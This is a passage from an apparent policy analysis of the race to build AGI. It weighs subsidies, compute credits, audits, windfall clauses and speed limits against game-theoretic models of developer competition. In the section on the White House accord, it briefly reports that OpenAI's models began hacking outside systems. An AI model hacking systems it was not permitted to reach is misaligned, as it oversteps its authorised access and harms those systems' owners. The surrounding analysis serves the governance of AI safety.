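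If developers had kept capability research at 50%, the probability would be about 46% under Gan's equations. Faster racing therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement, compared with 26% to 34% when safety research becomes more productive. The estimate of a quarter may be too high, because the model leaves out what developers earn during the takeoff period. This lets them spend 25% on safety and 75% on capability, with nothing left for customers.

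Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress favours restraint but does not guarantee it. In one version of their model, two firms can remain stuck in a race even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

Paying for safety is still worthwhile, but a minimum safety share is a weak standard on its own, because a developer can meet it by taking computing power from its customers and speed up at the same time. If a common rule also limited capability research, the 25% safety share would lower the probability to 4.1%.

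### When subsidies backfire

A sponsor could make computing power cheaper and hope that developers use some of it for safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

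Three numbers determine whether cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely. α measures how much safety improves when a developer uses more computing power on it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing power raises the risk when θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A subsidy leads it to double the computing power it uses for performance and for safety, which multiplies those odds by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to 4.8 to 1, or 83%. If θ is 2, they worsen to 2.8 to 1, or 74%, despite the extra computing power for safety.

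Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which language models became more helpful and less harmful at similar rates as they got larger, but the research measured harmful answers, not loss of control.

Subsidizing one developer can also backfire. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. A subsidy so large that rivals can no longer compete makes a disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer doesn't need to hurry and can take extensive safety precautions. But the sponsor would have created a dominant company, and a disaster may not be so unlikely if that company wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake.

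Choosing which developer to subsidize is also hard. Jensen and colleagues modeled halving the price of computing power for one of two developers. When better performance made safety moderately harder to achieve, subsidizing the more productive developer was best, because a bigger lead let it take more care. Subsidizing neither was best when better performance made safety much harder to achieve.

Supporting a slightly more cautious developer often reduced safety. Its rival took more risks to keep up, and the cautious developer couldn't always make up for the added danger. Supporting the cautious developer was reliably better only if its rival greatly underestimated how hard safety was and only the winner could cause a disaster.

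Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many sets of parameter values but did not prove these conclusions in general. They also didn't study the contract a sponsor would most want to offer, which gives a developer cheaper computing power in return for a binding safety commitment. They suggest it as future work.

In the Chicago model described earlier, extra resources can improve safety when there are only a few firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds that extra resources always bring AGI sooner and, above a critical number of firms, make it more dangerous. The critical number is the point at which firms start to race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

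Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A charitable fund can't limit that number. It also can't easily tell whether there are already more frontier developers than the critical number, so it shouldn't give them money without conditions.

### Rewards compared with penalties

A sponsor with legal powers can also punish unsafe developers. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and punishments in a race between two developers. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless one skips them and moves faster, but if it wins or ties, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

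If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, a pair of them finishes in two thirds of the time. The time saved is worth the risk to the pair if the chance of disaster is below 33%. But a careless developer also beats a careful one and takes the whole prize, so carelessness tends to spread unless the chance of disaster is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but competition makes them careless. If careless developers move s times as fast, the two limits are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

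These limits apply when the prize is close and much larger than what developers earn along the way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that careful developers often do better when the prize is far off, because steady income then matters more.

In the 2020 model, a careful developer can penalize a careless rival by slowing it down or reward a careful one by speeding it up, but either slows its own work. When the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, penalties usually prevent more carelessness than rewards. Rewards do better only if they slow the giver a lot and speed up the recipient much more. When the chance is below 33%, strong penalties can discourage fast development that would have been worth the risk, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when the size of the risk is unknown, and penalties potentially more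 effective when it is clearly high.

That advice is less useful to a sponsor worried about speed, because the reward in this model is extra speed. The model assumes that a developer that takes precautions can go as fast as it likes without causing a disaster. In Gan's model, speed is dangerous even when developers do safety research, because that research takes time. The rewards and penalties in the first model also come from competing developers instead of a government or a fund.

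Governments already use liability as a penalty in other industries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI and finds that liability can deter unsafe deployment if lawmakers design it well.

### Compute credits

A sponsor could give developers computing power to use only for safety research, instead of cash. But developers can easily move chips from one use to another. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Suppose a developer uses 5 units for safety research, 50 for capability research and 45 for customers. If a sponsor gives it 5 more units for safety research, it can move its own 5 to capability research. It then does no more safety research than before and 10% more capability research.

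The sponsor can require the developer to maintain its own safety research, but the requirement has to grow with the developer's computing power. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over four years. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it has 16 times as much after two years, and 20% of the original amount is only 1.25% of the new total.

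Such a requirement is also hard to enforce. A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but Gan notes that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research, and some research is both. A sponsor could reduce this problem by giving the credits to outside auditors who test the developer's models.

The source of the extra computing power for safety research also matters. Gan's paper considers a single developer whose regulator fixes how it divides its computing power. If the extra power is taken from serving customers, mostly early in the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. However, developers in a race would not hold capability research steady unless someone forced them to.

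### Public contracts and tax credits

Governments can favour safer developers when they buy AI. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) says American procurement standards already influence suppliers, including foreign ones, and suggests that such standards could require AI companies to meet set benchmarks for assessing risk. Current American rules are less demanding. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, agencies must ask vendors how they trained a model, how they reduce its risks and how it scored on tests of accuracy and bias. A vendor can answer these questions without reaching any particular level of safety.

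If a government treated bids from developers that meet a safety standard as 10% cheaper, the advantage would be worth about $50 million on a $500 million contract. To make up for a month's delay costing $5.5 billion, the preference would have to apply to about $55 billion of contracts. It is therefore more likely to persuade developers to run inexpensive tests than to give up a lead. It may also fail when a developer that doesn't meet the standard has the best model, because officials will be tempted to make an exception.

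A tax credit would let developers recover part of what they spend on safety. The credit would be worth little to a company with no taxable profits, such as Anthropic in autumn 2026, unless the government paid it out in cash. The tax authority would also have to decide which spending counts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on a better product. If a developer relabels $500 million of ordinary product work as safety, a 20% credit would give it $100 million without any additional safety work.

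Developers already have commercial reasons to prevent some accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models everyday errors by a language model that several companies use in competing products. Competition generally leads those companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The model's developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. The insurance paper argues that frontier developers also neglect research on rare catastrophes, so a sponsor should favour that work over fixing errors that customers notice.

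A government could withdraw existing tax breaks only from developers that fail a safety standard. This would give developers a reason to comply without putting more money into the race. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) says that such breaks help pay for the AI boom, and lists making data centres ineligible for federal tax preferences as one option.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions another reward, which protects developers from some lawsuits if they take certain steps, such as submitting to audits. This protection costs the government little at first, but it weakens liability as a deterrent. If the audits are poor, victims lose a right to compensation and the models are no safer.

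### Who decides whether a developer has passed

Existing laws don't give a sponsor much of a standard to use. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that they generally require companies to have safety and security policies but rarely specify how good those policies must be. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If a sponsor paid developers for following their own policies, the company that promised the least would qualify most easily.

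Current tests can't show that a frontier model is safe, so the sponsor should pay developers for actions that an inspector can confirm. These could include giving auditors full access to a model for a month, fixing the flaws they find, and protecting the model's weights to an agreed level of security.

An outside auditor could do the inspection. The White House accord commits its signatories to outside audits but doesn't require them to publish the findings. The sponsor should require publication, and should choose and pay the auditor itself, because an auditor that depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient.

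A government agency could also inspect models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports on an order that lets developers give the federal government access to new models up to 30 days before a wider release. A sponsor could make this access a condition of payment. But governments increasingly see AI as strategically important, so an agency may hesitate to fail one of its own country's leading developers.

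Private regulators also need a reason to look hard for unsafe behaviour. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) warns against paying them only when they catch it. Developers would learn to behave well when regulators put in more effort, which would leave regulators with little reason to invent better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

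The penalty for missing a flaw has to be large. Suppose a thorough inspection costs $1 million and a superficial one costs $200,000, but with a 10% chance that a later check will expose a missed flaw. The inspector saves $800,000 by being superficial, so it must stand to lose more than $8 million if it is caught. A contract covering many inspections would give it that much to lose. The sponsor also has to pay a second team to repeat some of the inspections.

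### How a developer could collect without being safer

If the sponsor pays for improvements on last year's safety work, a developer that expects the reward can put off work until the payments begin. The sponsor can make this harder by comparing new work with an average over several earlier years. It should also refuse to pay for anything the developer has already promised to do.

A developer could submit the model it sells for inspection while using a more capable one for its own research. Inspectors would then learn little about the developer's most dangerous system. The standard should therefore cover every model above an agreed capability level as soon as the developer starts using it, even if the developer never plans to release it.

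A developer could also drop a safeguard after passing. Suppose this would save it $50 million, and unannounced checks have a 25% chance of catching it. The sponsor would have to hold back more than $200 million of the developer's payment to make cheating unprofitable. A $1 billion fund split among three developers could hold back that much, but a smaller fund would need more frequent checks or legal penalties.

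Even an honest developer could use the reward to speed up. If the sponsor pays for tests that the developer would have run anyway, the developer has more money for chips. To detect this, the sponsor can require each developer to report how much computing power it uses for capability research, and have the auditor check the figure. If the figure rises sharply after the payments begin, the sponsor should investigate whether its payments are helping to fund the race.

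## Sharing the winner's gains and limiting speed for everyone

Equal payments to every developer weaken the race, but in the earlier example a sponsor would need $600 billion to halve the contest's part of the racing hurdle. A sponsor would spend much less if the winner gave away part of its winnings. Developers could also agree to slow down, or a government could make them.

### The windfall clause

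A windfall clause is a developer's promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. The expected cost to a company seems low when it makes the promise, because such profits are unlikely.

Bova and colleagues added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which firms take more risks the more they mind a rival winning. With the clause, firms mind less, because part of the prize goes to the same charities whoever wins.

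The size of the effect depends on how much firms value the charities. Let τ be the share the winner gives away, and let d measure how much a firm minds the money going to charity, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Winning safely is then worth 1 − τd instead of 1, and enmity falls from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose two firms have an enmity of 0.5, their abilities lie anywhere between 0 and 2 with equal probability, and each will know the other's ability once the race begins. The model's formulas give these results:

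| Share given away (τ) | Objection to the charities (d) | Enmity with the clause | Probability of disaster | Expected value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.2 | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
| All | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.33 | 16% | 0.53 |
| All | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |

Every clause in the table makes the race safer, but firms would sign only if they don't mind the charities much. They would promise the whole prize if d were below 0.42. Letting firms help choose the charities could therefore make them more willing to sign.

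Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the probability of disaster without a clause rises to 45%, and firms would promise everything as long as d was below 0.67. They would sign even if they would rather a rival won than the charities got the money.

A firm might still worry about being the only one to sign. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor joins.

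They also argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, which is true of close races. A leader ahead by 0.3 would choose a safety level of 0.6 without a clause. With d at 0.2, promising 45% of the prize would be enough for it to choose full safety, and would raise its expected value from 0.6 to 0.91. But a leader that is far ahead can be careful and still win without a clause. In the two-firm example, a leader that had promised the whole prize would prefer no clause if its lead exceeded 0.4, which happens 64% of the time. A sponsor should therefore get binding signatures before anyone knows who will lead.

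### Giving to charity or to rivals

Gan's formula also shows how sharing would affect the race. In the example with three developers, each developer is worth $100 billion and the winner gets another $300 billion. The table shows what happens if the winner gives away half of the $300 billion. Its probabilities come from Gan's results for races with similar hurdles.

| Who gets the $150 billion | Prize share (π) | Racing hurdle (a month) | Probability of catastrophe |
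|---|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps it | 0.50 | 8.3% | 75% |
| Charities | 0.33 | 5.8% | 53% to 66% |
| The two rivals, equally | 0.125 | 2.6% | About a third |

A donation to charity lowers the hurdle as much as a sponsor's promise of $100 billion to each developer. Sharing with rivals works better because it also raises what the losers receive. The winner ends up with $250 billion and each rival with $175 billion, so the gap between winning and losing falls from $300 billion to $75 billion. However, competition authorities might object to profit sharing because it gives rivals less reason to compete on price.

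### Objections to sharing

A smaller prize may discourage investment. If half of the extra money goes to charity, a developer's expected stake falls from $200 billion to $150 billion. But the chance of surviving to collect it rises, so the stake multiplied by that chance increases from $50 billion to between $51 billion and $71 billion. A developer that accepts Gan's estimate of the danger would therefore lose nothing by signing, but an investor who thinks the danger is negligible would see only the $50 billion drop in the stake, and might invest in a company that hadn't signed.

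It may also be impossible to make the winner pay. Bova and colleagues note that a company with a windfall might have enough power to disrupt legal proceedings. Companies can also change their promises to share a windfall before any windfall arrives. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit a stake in the company instead.

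A windfall clause also depends on how profit is defined. A developer could avoid reporting a windfall by spending its revenue on chips, which would speed up the race. The clause would be harder to evade if developers put shares in an independent trust at the start, because the trust would keep its stake however the company spent its revenue.

Money may also be only part of what developers want. In the model, the winner can divide the prize, but a company can't easily donate its prestige or its influence over governments. Suppose winning brings $300 billion in money, plus power that the developer values at another $300 billion. Giving away half of the money then lowers the hurdle only from 10.8% to 9.8% a month.

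### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

If one of three evenly matched developers dropped out, the racing hurdle would fall from 8.3% to 5.0%, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. But OpenAI would also have to help the leader without speeding it up, for instance by lending staff only for safety work. If every developer made the same promise, they might race to reach the trigger, because the first to reach it would get its rivals' help.

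The promise has had no visible effect on competition so far. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was still racing Anthropic in mathematics and new models. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is safe enough and close enough for the promise to apply.

### When one developer slows down

A developer could also slow down and hope that its rivals follow. Gan tests this by fixing one developer's research share and letting the other two respond.

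| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe, one restrained | Probability of catastrophe, all restrained | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, one developer nearly stops capability research and its rivals slow from 50% to 35%. Most of the improvement comes from that one developer's slowdown. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the probability of catastrophe would have been about 61% instead of 57%.

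The restrained developer's chance of winning falls from 33% to about 1%. Its expected value, which accounts for catastrophe but not for the longer wait, drops from $50 billion to about $45 billion, while each rival's rises to about $107 billion. Under a common rule, each of the three would have an expected value of about $188 billion.

Small acts of restraint may achieve even less. When one developer slows slightly, each rival becomes more likely to win. The rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but a further month's lead also adds more to its chance of winning, which is a reason to speed up. In Gan's model, the reason to slow down is stronger if the winner's extra value, divided by what each developer is worth without it, exceeds N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers. For three developers this threshold is 3, the same as the ratio in the example,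 so rivals don't respond to a small change. With four developers and the same ratio, they would speed up, because the threshold is 8.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because, in their model, a credible commitment to go slower makes rivals slow down too. Their firms divide resources between speed and safety, so a firm under less pressure can move resources into safety. Gan's developers can't do this because the model holds their safety research fixed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant if developers would use the extra time for safety work, and Gan's is more relevant if they would use it to try to win.

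### Watching each other

Developers might limit their speed without a rule requiring it if each could see when a rival sped up and could respond. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose products are safe as long as their capabilities stay below a level set by safety knowledge, which improves at a steady rate. Once either firm exceeds that level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

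Suppose that at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 40% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 20%. Safety knowledge advances at half that speed. The risk of disaster beyond the safe level is constant, and the firms discount future profits at 25% a year.

If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit grows 10 percentage points a year faster. When the annual risk is below 10%, this gain outweighs the risk and both race. If its rival always races, a firm gains 20 points a year by racing too. So when the risk is between 10% and 20%, each firm races if it expects the other to, even though both would prefer that neither did. Above 20%, a firm does better by holding back even if the other races.

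In the equilibrium where firms hold back, a leader waits for its rival to catch up, and then both advance at the pace of safety knowledge. But a leader already too far beyond the safe level keeps racing, because waiting would mean years of lost growth and continued danger. Developers who want to rely on this restraint therefore have to start before the leader reaches that point.

Now suppose each firm can hide its newest model temporarily, and each would race forever if it caught the other cheating. The formula implies that an 11% annual risk is enough to keep both firms from racing only if models stay hidden for less than about eight months. At 15% the limit rises to about four years, and above 20% there is no limit. If all these rates were four times as high, the eight-month limit would fall to two months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could shorten the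 delay by working inside the company and reporting on models before release.

The model makes restraint look easier than it is for AI developers. Its firms know exactly how much capability is safe and face no risk below that level. Nobody can measure that level, or the risk below it, for frontier AI. The model also has only two firms, while each AI developer has to watch several rivals and hope that none of them misjudges the danger.

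### The White House accord

President Trump, five AI developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord shows what developers have been willing to promise. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and summarises the text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

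1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** makes its own assessment of the controls.
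4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

Gan doesn't expect the accord to slow the race, and adds that writing the four layers into law would make them binding but still let each developer choose its own speed. Even a voluntary promise to slow down would probably fail, because each signatory could gain by breaking it.

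In support of the accord, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said it would give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He also called it a start that the whole industry could agree on. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said safety is how companies earn trust. Amodei also signed, but told reporters it was only "a start".

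The accord could improve safety without changing the pace of AI development. Outside auditors and board members may catch problems that managers would prefer to ignore. Basu notes that the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get. A company could give its auditor a narrow task and still keep its promise.

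### Competition law

Developers that agree on a pace of development may violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. Customers benefit when developers race to improve their models, so an agreement to improve them more slowly could look like a cartel.

American law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance on joint research ventures and standard setting. Authorities judge qualifying arrangements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harm to competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. A research limit that reduces the risk of catastrophe has a better claim to this treatment than a price agreement. In Gan's model, the limit also frees computing power to serve customers, though they wait longer for better AI models. The model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers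 would be better off overall.

The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise competition concerns, so developers may be reluctant to discuss the pace of development there. A law limiting speed would be safer for them than a private agreement, and would also bind companies that refused to join. If developers do meet to discuss safety, they should keep prices, customers and release plans off the agenda and have a government official present.

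### Paying only those who comply

A reward can support a common rule by giving developers something to lose if they break it. In the three-developer example, a developer that secretly gets a month ahead gains about $5.3 billion. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the reward each developer stands to lose must be more than $10.6 billion, or about $32 billion for all three. With a 90% chance, a total of about $18 billion would be enough. A $1 billion fund is far too small for this, but it could pay for inspectors and for tools that measure how developers use their chips, while a government handles the penalties.

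*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a scheme that punishes only developers that break a promise. Two developers can agree to take precautions, and one that breaks the agreement loses speed. If either refuses to agree, neither faces a penalty. In short races, these commitments produced good outcomes at every level of risk in the model, unlike penalties for all risk-taking. But a frontier developer that refuses to sign can endanger everyone, so a sponsor shouldn't rely on developers volunteering. It could start payments only when every major developer has joined, although the last to join could then demand extra money. Offering all developers the same public terms, with a deadline, would make that harder.

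The winner's gains could fund a much larger reward. Suppose every developer agrees in advance that the winner will pay $75 billion to each rival that kept to the speed limit. A developer has a two-in-three chance of losing the race, so with a 50% chance of being caught, breaking the limit would reduce its expected income by $25 billion. The payments would also narrow the gap between winning and losing, so getting a month ahead would be worth only about $1.6 billion. A winner caught breaking the limit should pay more, since it would otherwise escape the penalty. Competition authorities would have to approve the payments, and the developers would have to place the necessary shares in a trust before the race was decided.
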